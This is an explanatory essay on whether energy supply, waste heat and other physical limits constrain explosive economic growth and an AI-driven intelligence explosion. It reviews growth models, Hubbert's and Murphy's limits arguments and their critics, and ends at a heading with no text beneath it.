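# Energy and physical limits as arguments against explosive growth and an intelligence explosion

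## What are explosive growth and an intelligence explosion, and why do some models predict them?

Gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year, grows at about 3% a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that AI able to do most human work could push this rate above 30%, which they call explosive growth. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that design better AI systems. Either could in principle happen without the other.

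Both ideas face an objection from physics. Machines need energy, the Earth receives a limited amount of it, and power stations take years to build. The geologist M. King Hubbert and the physicist Tom Murphy held that exponential growth on a finite planet must be brief. The strength of this objection to explosive growth depends on how far away the limits are and how fast energy supply can grow before it reaches them. It also depends on what the growth models assume about energy, which is very little.

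### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially, and it always takes the same time to double. The doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the continuous growth rate, which is ln(1 + g) for yearly growth of g. An economy therefore doubles in about 23 years at 3% a year (0.693 / 0.0296) and in about 2.6 years at 30% (0.693 / 0.262). After ten years, it is about a third larger at 3% growth and almost fourteen times its original size at 30%.

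Many of the models also let the growth rate itself rise. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is whatever is growing. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. If p is 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy that needed 23 years for its first doubling would then need 11.5 for the next and under 6 for the one after, and would pass every finite size within 46 years.

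As far as Ord can tell, nobody in the field believes this literally. Something stops the process first, and the equation is useful only if a lot of growth happens before it stops.

### Davidson's argument from history

Davidson (2021) used the 30% threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He started from two trends. Since about 1900, output per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady 2% a year, but over ten thousand years, growth has sped up. In his data, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Simply extending this longer trend gives growth of 30% a year within a few decades.

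Davidson's explanation is based on accumulable inputs. An input to production is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital, meaning machines and buildings, is accumulable because people can invest output in making more. For most of history, labour was accumulable too, because more food meant more surviving children. Ideas were also accumulable, because more people came up with more ideas.

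If you double the number of workers and factories, output should double, because you could in principle copy every factory with its staff. You don't need to double the stock of ideas, since any number of factories can use the same design. But if ideas double as well, each factory becomes more productive, and output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns, and it makes growth accelerate.

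Around 1880, the link between output and population broke. As incomes rose in the industrialising countries, families began having fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. More output then made people richer instead of increasing their number. Capital and ideas alone did not give increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating.

AI could restore the link between output and labour. If machines can do any job a person can do, and for less money, an economy can again use its output to add labour. More ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI workers, and those workers produce more ideas.

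The historical evidence for the theory is limited. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from each other ten thousand years ago and found that their technology in 1500 ranked exactly in order of their starting populations. The theory predicts this ranking, but five regions are a small sample. The ancient GWP figures are also poor enough to fit a rival account, in which growth jumped once, around the industrial revolution. Davidson replies that a past jump gives little reason to rule out another.

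He concludes in the report that the probability of explosive growth this century is more than 10%. He gets this by multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth then follows. Elsewhere he puts the overall probability at about 30% by 2100, which is compatible with the first figure because that figure is a lower bound. He also gives less than even odds that a bottleneck (an input or task that lags behind the rest and holds back total output) would prevent 30% growth, though he admits he spent very little time on that question. Mainstream forecasters were much more sceptical. In the survey he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% a year to 2100.

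### Erdil and Besiroglu's two models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a paper for the research institute Epoch AI that they revised in 2024, turned the argument into equations simple enough to check by hand. The first model is

Y = AK^β

Y is output. K is the stock of everything people can build, including AI workers once AI can replace human ones. A is technology, or how much output the economy gets from a given K. β measures how strongly output responds to K. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output.

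Technology improves through research, but ideas get harder to find:

(1/A)(dA/dt) ∝ A^(−φ) I^λ

Here I is research spending, λ measures how much extra spending speeds research up, and φ measures how quickly progress slows as the easy ideas run out. The model gives hyperbolic growth whenever

λ/φ + β > 1

To see why, suppose output doubles and society keeps investing the same share of it. In time, K doubles. Research spending also doubles, which raises technology by a factor of 2^(λ/φ) before harder ideas slow progress to its old pace. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the US economy, so technology rises by about a quarter. If β is 1, output is now 2^1.32, or 2.5 times, what it was. The first doubling has led to more than another doubling, and the next will come sooner.

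The break-even value of β is 0.68. With human labour fixed, only ordinary capital accumulates, and its exponent is around 0.3. The sum is then 0.62, so the same algebra produces no explosion today. With AI workers included in K, growth would still accelerate if β were well below 1, as long as it exceeded 0.68. β would be below 1 if production also depended on something that could not expand along with everything else, as energy might be.

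The second model drops new ideas altogether. Output comes from labour and capital, Y = AL^0.7 K^0.3, with A held constant. L now counts digital workers as well as people, and savings buy more of both L and K. Ignoring wear and tear, and using figures for the US economy in 2019, the long-run growth rate comes out at about

g ≈ 1262 × s / c^0.7

where s is the share of output saved and c is the cost in dollars of a digital worker. For c, Erdil and Besiroglu took an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and priced that much computing at $15,000. Since 15,000^0.7 is about 838, saving 20% of output gives 1262 × 0.2 / 838, which is 0.30. A 20% saving rate is ordinary by Western standards, so this model reaches explosive growth with no technological progress at all.

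The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, which is within the range of estimates, growth drops to about 6%. If chips wear out at 30% a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%, a level some East Asian countries have reached. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots. On the paper's own chip figures, $15,000 looks like the cost of one year of a digital worker's time, but the equation requires a purchase price. Buying the hardware and three years of power for one brain's worth of computing comes to about $37,500, which lowers the formula's result to about 16%. However, hardware prices were halving roughly every two and a half years when the paper was written, and better software could cut the cost further, which would raise growth.

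A third argument applies even if AI can never do some tasks. How much those tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, a scarce input can cap output no matter how abundant the others become. But if AI makes 90% of tasks very cheap and the elasticity is one half, output still rises about a hundredfold as people move to the remaining 10%. If that rise happened within a decade or two, growth would be explosive during that period.

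Other authors have found similar results. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a family of models of full automation, whose outcomes range from a moderate speed-up in growth to output that reaches infinity in finite time.

In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In their discussion, they say that if automation is nearly complete, explosive growth is "about as likely as not", which they define as a 33% to 66% chance. These estimates are consistent only if such automation is very likely this century, or if they use "about even" loosely.

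### Where energy stands in the equations

Neither model has a separate term for energy. In the first, power stations are part of K, and the economy can build more of them as easily as anything else. In the second, energy appears only inside c. The calculation assumes a chip that costs $30,000 to buy and another $30,000 to power over three years, an allowance that Erdil and Besiroglu describe as conservative.

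So energy can affect growth in the second model only through its price. If electricity cost twice as much, a $15,000 digital worker would cost $22,500, and growth would fall from 30% to about 23%. The model cannot represent a shortage, because the billionth digital worker costs the same as the first, however much electricity the others are already using. In a real economy, a surge in demand would raise the price of power, or there might be none to buy until someone built more power plants. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their calculation leaves out such price effects. They discuss energy separately as a possible bottleneck, and judge it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth this century.

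### The intelligence explosion and its three loops

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design a still better machine. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. No physical process will do that, so the looser definition is easier to test.

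*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops that need very different amounts of energy.

- **Software.** AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways to use a trained model. The improved AI can run on the chips that already exist, so this loop needs no new power supply in principle.
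- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips. They measure progress here in operations per joule, the unit of energy, so a better chip does more work with the same electricity. Somebody still has to manufacture the new chips.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chips. Every additional chip draws power, so at a given efficiency this loop needs energy in proportion to its growth.

The software loop might still need more energy indirectly. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and Chan and colleagues report that a software-only explosion looks impossible if those experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to say whether they must. If they must, software progress depends on more chips and eventually more electricity.

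The time each cycle of a feedback loop takes also slows growth. Ord calls this the generation time and points out that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. For software, the longest step is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. For hardware, it is manufacturing and construction, which take years.

Current estimates suggest that the software loop does not yet sustain itself but might once AI research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many AI benchmarks, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising. Chan and colleagues cite more optimistic estimates, in which the pace of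 progress increases tenfold in about a year and a half, but these assume that AI already does all of the research and that no other bottleneck slows it.

An intelligence explosion could then lead to explosive growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI systems doing research to drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, with rapid industrial expansion to follow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model both processes together, so that better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their simulation, growth goes to infinity within six years with software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere.

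An intelligence explosion could also happen without explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not much better at most other work. That would be a kind of intelligence explosion on existing hardware, but GWP might hardly change.

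## Why did Hubbert and Murphy hold that exponential growth must be brief?

The growth models treat energy as another thing an economy can buy or build. Hubbert and Murphy instead started from energy and materials and worked out how long a physical quantity can keep doubling. Both concluded that the growth of the past two centuries is a short episode in human history.

Hubbert argued that exponential growth must be brief in his 1976 essay *Exponential Growth as a Transient Phenomenon in Human History*, which MIT Press reprinted in 1993. He had already made the full case to a congressional subcommittee in June 1974, in his *Testimony to Hearing on the National Energy Conservation Policy Act of 1974*, which this account follows and quotes. The bill called for a plan to hold the growth of US energy use to 2% a year, but Hubbert talked about growth in general instead.

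### Three curves and a chessboard

Hubbert began with three ways a quantity can grow. It can grow exponentially forever. It can grow exponentially for a while and then level off, as a population does when it fills its habitat or hydroelectric capacity does when a region runs out of rivers to dam. Or it can rise, peak and fall to zero, as the output of coal, oil or metal ore must once people have used up the deposits.

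All three curves look the same at the start, so you can't tell from a long record of steady growth which one you are on. It is also hard to see how close the end is, because when use doubles at a steady pace, each doubling period uses about as much as all the earlier ones combined. World oil production doubled about every ten years from 1880, and half of all the oil produced by 1970 was produced after 1960. If people use 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in successive periods, they have used 15 in total, and they will use 16 in the next. A resource that is half gone therefore has about one doubling period left.

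To show that nothing physical can grow exponentially forever, Hubbert used the old story of a man who asks a king for one grain of wheat on the first square of a chessboard and twice as many on each square after that. The whole board needs about 2^64 grains. Hubbert counted the grains in a small measure of wheat and calculated that the board would need 2,000 times the world's annual crop. He also considered cars, whose numbers were doubling every ten years. Starting from one American car, 64 doublings would produce enough cars to cover all the land on Earth to a depth of a thousand miles.

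Hubbert concluded that even with plenty of energy and materials, "the earth will not tolerate more than a few tens of doublings". A human population starting from a single couple needs just under 31 doublings to reach the 3.9 billion people alive in 1974. If those doublings were spread over a million years, each took about 32,000 years on average, but in 1974 the population was doubling every 35 years. Ten more doublings would have produced 4 trillion people, with about 37 square metres of land each.

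Hubbert also claimed that most of the possible doublings had already happened. The chessboard example can't establish this without an estimate of how far each quantity can grow, and he offered hardly any estimates except for fossil fuels and sunlight. He put the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface at 120,000 terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts) and thought that solar power could "easily" meet all human needs. With enough of it, he said, the growth rates of the previous century could continue for a considerable time. But he expected crowding, pollution, food supply and the effects on other species to stop growth before a shortage of energy did.

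These limits are much harder to measure than sunlight, so "a few tens" is a very loose bound. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and thirty multiply it by about a billion. Someone who expects explosive growth could fully accept Hubbert's argument and still think the economy has ten doublings left.

### Money and matter

Hubbert said that two centuries of industrial growth had produced an "exponential-growth culture", whose laws, finance and customs assume that growth will continue. He used money as an example of the difficulties this would cause when growth slowed. Money is a system of accounting and can compound for ever, unlike the physical things it buys. If money grows at the interest rate i and physical output grows at the rate a, the amount of money per unit of output grows at i − a, and so do prices. Once output stops growing, a society must therefore accept either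 permanent inflation or an interest rate of zero.

He tested this on the United States. Energy production there grew by 6.9% a year from 1850 to 1907 and by only about 1.8% a year after 1910, while interest rates stayed near 7%. Prices had been fairly stable for a century, apart from wartime, and began their long rise about when growth slowed.

This is the weakest part of Hubbert's case. An interest rate is not the rate at which the money supply grows, and one coincidence of dates in one country is little evidence. Hubbert also used energy and pig iron as measures of all industrial output, which leaves out the possibility that output grows faster than energy use. Murphy later had to address that possibility.

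In a January 1974 lecture, *World's Energy Economy*, Hubbert estimated that the whole era of industrial growth would last about three centuries, but he did not predict a collapse. He saw no insurmountable physical or biological difficulty in what would follow. A year earlier, in *Survey of World Energy Resources* (1973), he had called the problem "not an energy crisis but a cultural crisis".

### The oil forecast

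Hubbert became famous for a more specific prediction. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), he reasoned that the output of any exhaustible fuel must start and end at zero, and that the area under the curve of output over time can't exceed the total that people will ever extract. If you know that total and the output so far, you have little freedom in drawing the rest of the curve.

Hubbert assumed a total of 150 billion barrels of US crude oil, of which about 52 billion had already been extracted. On that estimate, production would peak in about 1965. In case the estimate was too low, he added another 50 billion barrels, equal to eight oil fields the size of the giant East Texas field. This increase of a third delayed the peak by only about five years, to about 1970.

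US oil output did peak in 1970, at 9.64 million barrels a day, and the Department of Energy's annual figures show that it had fallen to 4.95 million by 2008. In 1974 a congressman asked Hubbert whether the country would ever exceed the 1970 figure. Hubbert guessed that it would not, but he declined to rule it out.

The US Energy Information Administration reported in *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019) that US crude output reached 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018, driven mainly by horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which release oil from dense rock. Output averaged 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, a record for any country, according to the agency's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026).

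The fullest attack on Hubbert is Deming's *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (2023), published in the journal of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. Deming spends several pages on Hubbert's part in technocracy, a 1930s movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, and calls its plans "perhaps the most totalitarian scheme in human history". Hubbert's politics may explain why the idea of limits appealed to him, but they don't affect whether his forecast was right.

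Deming's production figures agree with the official ones, except that he treats 2019 as a peak, while the EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition* shows higher totals in 2023 and 2024. He puts cumulative US production at 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021. Adding the EIA's figures for 2022 through 2025 brings the total to nearly 260 billion, well above Hubbert's generous estimate of 200 billion.

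Deming also makes the good technical objection that Hubbert drew a single peak for US oil production, despite saying repeatedly that a production curve could have "one or more maxima". Hubbert's 1956 paper even included an example. Oil output in Illinois peaked, declined for decades and then rose to a much higher peak after geologists began surveying with seismographs in 1937. Hydraulic fracturing later had roughly the same effect on national output.

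So forecasts that treat the recoverable stock of a resource as fixed have proved wrong. The oil in the ground is finite, which Deming himself calls "indisputable", but the amount people can extract depends on their technology.

The arithmetic of doublings has held up much better. From 1880 to 1930, US oil output doubled every 8.7 years. At that rate, output would have grown from 9.64 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 770 million by 2025. It actually reached 13.6 million, half a doubling in 55 years, despite a technological revolution. The exponential phase ended, though geology need not be the reason. Deming cites the anthracite mines of Pennsylvania, whose output followed a neat Hubbert curve because demand fell, with plenty of coal still underground.

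### Murphy's extrapolation

Murphy's argument avoids the mistake in the oil forecast, because no new technique can increase the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He published it on his blog, Do the Math, in 2011 and revised it for Nature Physics as *Limits to economic growth* (2022).

World energy use has typically grown by 2% to 3% a year over the past century. Murphy chose 2.3% because it multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. At that rate, energy use would rise from 18 TW today to about 100 TW in 2100 and 1,000 TW in 2200. It would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years and the output of the Sun in 1,300. After another 1,100 years it would exceed the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, which is impossible if only because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

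Murphy's original post, *Galactic-scale energy* (2011), shows that raising the limit on energy supply prolongs exponential growth only briefly. Solar panels of 20% efficiency on every square metre of land would supply about 7,000 TW, and energy use, starting from 12 TW, would reach that level in 275 years. Making the panels perfectly efficient adds 70 years. Covering the oceans too adds 55, and capturing the sunlight that the Earth now reflects adds 16. Together, these improvements raise the limit about 25-fold and postpone the end of growth by about 140 years.

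Murphy expects energy growth to stop much earlier than the limit he calculated, as population levels off and fossil fuels decline. His calculation shows only that growth at the historical rate can't last more than a few centuries. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner, within decades at 30% a year.

### Waste heat

Nuclear fusion might seem to offer a way around the limit on sunlight. But almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Murphy therefore set the heat coming in equal to the heat going out and solved for the temperature T:

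T = [(F(1 − α) + p₀e^(r(t − t₀))) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

- F is the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre.
- α is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.293, so F(1 − α) is what it absorbs.
- p₀ is human energy use in the starting year t₀, divided by the area of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun. For the year 2000 it was about 0.1 watts per square metre.
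- e^(r(t − t₀)) is exponential growth from that year to year t. The rate r is 0.023, or a factor of ten per century.
- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, which links temperature to radiated power. The 4 is there because the Earth absorbs sunlight over a disc but radiates from a whole sphere, which has four times the area.
- The 33 is the warming, in degrees, from greenhouse gases, which Murphy simply adds at the end.

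With today's p₀, the formula gives 288 kelvin, or 15°C, which is about right for the Earth's average surface temperature. Waste heat now adds almost nothing to that temperature. Murphy estimates that it is about a tenth of the heat imbalance behind current climate change. But if energy use grows 2.3% a year, the surface reaches 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, in just over 400 years.

Most of the warming from waste heat comes in the last century before the boiling point. The formula gives 1.4 degrees of warming two centuries before that point, 13 degrees one century before, and 85 degrees when it is reached.

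The greenhouse term is crude because it leaves out the extra water vapour that a hotter atmosphere would hold, which would trap more heat. A better term would probably make the date earlier. More importantly, the equation applies only to energy sources other than sunlight. Solar panels add much less heat because they mostly redirect energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but growth in solar power would reach the limit on sunlight at around the same time. The two dates are close because waste heat becomes unbearable roughly when it is comparable to the sunlight that already warms the planet.

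### From energy to money

These limits on energy use do not yet limit GWP, which measures economic value. Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, has been falling by about 1% a year. Murphy attributes recent GWP growth of about 3% a year to roughly 2% growth in energy use and 1% growth in output per unit of energy. If intensity kept falling forever, output could keep growing on a fixed supply of energy. Economists use the term "decoupling" for output growing faster than energy use.

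Murphy first answered that efficiency has limits. Electric motors already turn 80% to 90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. In *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011), he estimated that engines and power stations that run on heat account for two-thirds of energy use and can't improve by much more than a factor of two. He guessed that the whole economy had about one doubling of efficiency left, which would take 70 years at 1% a year. He acknowledged that computers had come to do the same work with far less energy. That is a large exception if the new workers are computers, as they are in Erdil and Besiroglu's models.

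Once efficiency stops improving, all further growth has to come from activities that need hardly any energy or materials, such as counselling or trading art. Suppose these activities make up half the economy when physical growth stops, and the economy still grows tenfold each century. The physical half stays the same size, so its share of the economy drops from 50% to 5% in a hundred years and to 0.5% in two hundred. People would then spend almost none of their income on food, energy and materials.

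Murphy finds this absurd. Everyone needs these things and nobody can produce more of them, so he thinks their price must settle at some level above zero. If they were nearly free, one person could buy them all and raise the price. Their share of the economy would therefore stop falling, and since their quantity is fixed, the whole economy would stop growing. In the 2011 post he added that somebody has to grow the food, and that farmers' wages would collapse relative to everyone else's if food fell to 1% of the economy. That assumes the number of farmers stays about the same, so it would not apply if machines did the farming.

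Murphy admitted in the same post that this step from physics to economics was "a stretch outside my usual comfort zone".

### Smith's reply

Murphy's best-known version of the argument is *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), a dialogue on Do the Math based on a dinner conversation with an economics professor. The economist Noah Smith wrote a scathing reply on his blog, Noahpinion, and reposted it years later because people were still citing the dialogue.

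Smith accepts that energy use can't grow forever and that waste heat would eventually boil the planet. But he objects that this has nothing to do with economics as economists practise it, because by long-term growth they mean growth over decades. He says Murphy "failed to say anything useful" about the next hundred years. This is a strong reply at 2.3% growth, but it doesn't apply to explosive growth, which would reach the same limits within the period economists care about.

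Smith also thinks the two men disagree partly about the meaning of "growth". Murphy concedes that people could go on gaining knowledge and improving their lives with a fixed supply of energy, but he calls this development, while economists would call it growth. Smith's example is a virtual world whose inhabitants keep inventing new things to enjoy. Murphy had objected that some people would refuse to live in one. Smith answers that a hundred holdouts whose lives never improve would not stop the total from rising. He is right about the total, but the computers running that world would need energy, so its inhabitants would have to keep getting more value out of each joule.

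The main dispute is about prices. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson, another economist, summarised Murphy's premise as the claim that exponential growth stops if any small but necessary part of the economy fails to grow. Smith replies that air is essential and its supply is fixed, yet it costs nothing. Nobody tries to corner the market in air, because the price would rise as they bought and they would probably lose money when they sold.

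This shows that one rich person could not buy up all the energy, and that a necessity can be free. But air is free because there is far more of it than anyone wants to breathe, whereas Murphy is describing a case where people's energy use has already reached its physical limit. Energy would become as cheap as air only if people stopped wanting more of it as they grew richer, or could easily replace it with something else (a high elasticity of substitution).

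Even if the physical share of the economy has a floor, how much the economy can grow without using more energy depends on how low that floor is. In one of Murphy's illustrations, the share can't fall below 25%, a figure he calls arbitrary. An economy that starts with a 50% physical share can then double once before growth stops. With a floor of 5% it could grow tenfold, and with a floor of 0.5% a hundredfold.

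## How much growth do the physical ceilings leave room for?

A physical ceiling limits how large an economy can get, and therefore how long fast growth can last, but it doesn't stop fast growth from starting. Growing by 30% in one year only requires room for an economy 30% larger, and a decade of growth at that rate requires room for one about fourteen times as large. At 30% a year, the economy would take decades to reach Murphy's limits, so it matters how many decades, and how large the economy would be by then.

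### Thirty per cent a year

Suppose world energy use starts at Murphy's figure of 18 TW and energy intensity stays constant, so energy use grows as fast as GWP, at 30% a year. Energy use then reaches a given ceiling in ln(ceiling / 18 TW) / ln 1.3 years, where ln 1.3 is about 0.262.

Murphy's lowest ceiling was the 7,000 TW that solar panels covering all land could supply. Energy use would reach that level in about 23 years, after growing 390-fold. In 35 years, it would equal all the sunlight striking the Earth, about 173,000 TW.

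If the energy came from fusion, fission or fossil fuels, waste heat would matter sooner. After 16 years it would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the Earth by about 0.6°C according to Murphy's temperature equation. This warming is modest, but the heat would be doubling every 2.6 years.

Falling energy intensity lengthens these times, but at today's rate of about 1% a year it makes almost no difference. A more generous assumption has energy use still growing two-thirds as fast as GWP, as it does now. With GWP growing 30% a year, energy use would then grow 20% a year, and intensity would have to fall by almost 8% a year.

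| Years until energy use reaches the ceiling, with GWP growing 30% a year | Constant intensity | Intensity falls 1% a year | Energy use grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solar waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | 16 | 17 | 23 |
| Solar power from all land | 23 | 24 | 33 |
| All sunlight striking the Earth | 35 | 36 | 50 |

With the extra ten years in the second row, GWP would be more than 5,000 times its present size when energy use reached 7,000 TW, compared with 390 times if intensity stayed constant. But to avoid the ceilings altogether, intensity would have to fall by 23% a year.

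Faster growth would also speed up the shift in prices that Murphy describes. In his example, the physical share of the economy fell from 50% to 5% over a century of 2.3% growth. At 30% growth, this would take about nine years. If the share can't fall that far, as Murphy argues, growth without extra energy would end within a decade. Even if it can, wages and prices would have to adjust to a tenfold shift in those nine years.

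These figures assume steady 30% growth. In the hyperbolic models the growth rate keeps rising, so the economy would reach the same ceilings sooner.

At ordinary growth rates, the room for growth depends much more on productivity. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) combines simple economic and physical models and finds that waste heat either never constrains growth or does so in a few hundred years, depending on which plausible parameters are used. It also calculates that productivity gains at the historical rate could support economic and population growth totalling 1.2% a year. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary growth, but it is only a twenty-fifth of the rate that counts as explosive.

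### Could AI boil the Earth in 67 years?

In April 2026, Nachtrieb and Smith, in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, applied Murphy's kind of reasoning to AI. Their formula for the time until growth hits a limit is

t = k/r

Here r is the continuous growth rate of energy demand. For a limit on yearly energy use, k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that limit to current demand. World energy use is 633 exajoules (EJ, or billion billion joules) a year in their data, and the sunlight striking the Earth delivers about 5.5 million EJ a year. The ratio is about 8,600, so k is 9.1. Because k is a logarithm, a limit a thousand times higher adds only 6.9 to k.

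They consider five limits. The table gives the times their formulas imply at 3% and 15% growth, and adds the case of 30% a year (r = 0.262).

| Limit | k at 15% growth | Years at 3% | Years at 15% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all sunlight striking the Earth | 9.1 | 303 | 61 | 35 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | 10.0 | 333 | 67 | 38 |
| Non-renewable fuels run out | 22.0 | 680 | 147 | 86 |
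| Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 1,020 | 204 | 117 |
| Expansion to other stars would have to exceed the speed of light | 35.5 | 1,343 | 237 | 129 |

The non-renewable fuel is almost entirely deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors might one day burn. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold over twenty million times as much energy in deuterium as remains in coal, oil, gas and uranium combined. For this limit, k depends on the total energy used rather than the yearly rate. Despite the size of the supply, growth of 15% a year would exhaust the deuterium in a century and a half.

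They claim that the Earth would boil in 67 years at "the 15% growth rates currently demonstrated by AI infrastructure". But 15% is the recent growth rate of electricity demand from data centres, which used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The calculation applies that rate to the 633 EJ of energy the world uses for all purposes, so it assumes that energy use for cars, steelworks and home heating is growing as fast as data centres' electricity demand.

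The calculation should start from the energy data centres use now, roughly 1.5 EJ a year, which would have to grow about 420-fold to reach 633 EJ. At 15% growth a year, this takes ln(420)/0.15, or about 40 years, so boiling would be about 107 years away instead of 67. Other energy use, growing at 2% a year, would be too small by then to change the answer much.

A smaller error works in the opposite direction, making the date about five years too late. A k of 10 requires the Earth to start at 255 kelvin, roughly its temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of 288 kelvin gives a k of 9.3. The corrected answer is a little over a century.

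Nachtrieb and Smith run a computer simulation in which energy demand from AI grows at 15% and all other demand grows at 2%. Supply keeps up with demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200. By then the Earth would have been hotter than the boiling point of water for about 70 years, so the simulation evidently leaves out their own heat limit.

Five years of data is also little evidence for a century of 15% growth. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow it, including higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data. They conclude that if the growth continues, collecting solar energy in space is "the obvious next step". Steven Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from this, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

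The mismatch matters less for explosive growth. If AI made the whole economy grow by 30% a year at constant energy intensity, total energy use would also grow by 30% a year, and 633 EJ would be the right starting point.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect the Earth's limited capacity to shed heat to become the main bottleneck for AI "in the coming decades". This looks too early at current growth rates. Data centres give off about 0.05 TW of heat. If that grows 15% a year, it will take about 70 years to reach 1,200 TW, which is about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would warm the planet by 0.6°C.

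### Limits short of boiling

The 67-year calculation stops at the boiling point, which is arbitrary because people would be in serious trouble long before then. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on the computing blog DSHR's Blog, makes this objection. Quantifying it requires knowing how much warming is too much.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) collects three warming thresholds from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6 degrees might cause global biodiversity to collapse, according to models that include how species depend on one another. At 12 degrees, heat stress could make large regions uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals. At about 42 degrees, the atmosphere could enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which the planet loses much of its water. The first two thresholds depend on which species are alive today, while the third rests on fairly general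 physics.

They link waste heat to warming with an equation that simplifies to

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + q)^(1/4) − 1

where T₀ is the temperature without waste heat, ΔT is the warming, and q is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. With T₀ at 288 kelvin, you can turn this around to find the energy use that produces each threshold, and then the time to reach it from 18 TW.

| Warming | Non-solar energy use | Years at 30% growth |
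|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 10,000 TW | 24 |
| 12 degrees | 21,000 TW | 27 |
| 42 degrees | 88,000 TW | 32 |
| 85 degrees (boiling) | 220,000 TW | 36 |

Replacing the boiling point with a realistic threshold shortens the period of explosive growth by about a third. Faster growth has a bigger effect on the amount of warning, since going from 6 degrees of warming to boiling takes about three centuries at 1% growth and twelve years at 30%.

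Balbi and Lingam think their equation probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere as the planet heats up. It gives only a global average for a highly simplified planet, and they don't present it as a climate forecast. In their calculations, which start from energy use at the beginning of industrialisation, even 1% annual growth in energy use makes the planet uninhabitable in under a thousand years.

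Switching to solar power helps less than you might expect, because panels are darker than the surfaces they cover and absorb sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. For perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels, Balbi and Lingam find that the extra heat is about 30% of the power produced. By their equation, covering the planet with such panels would warm it by about 27 degrees. Real panels at 20% efficiency need five times as much area for the same power, so on bright ground such as desert the extra heat could equal the electricity they generate.

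### Replies from the growth modellers

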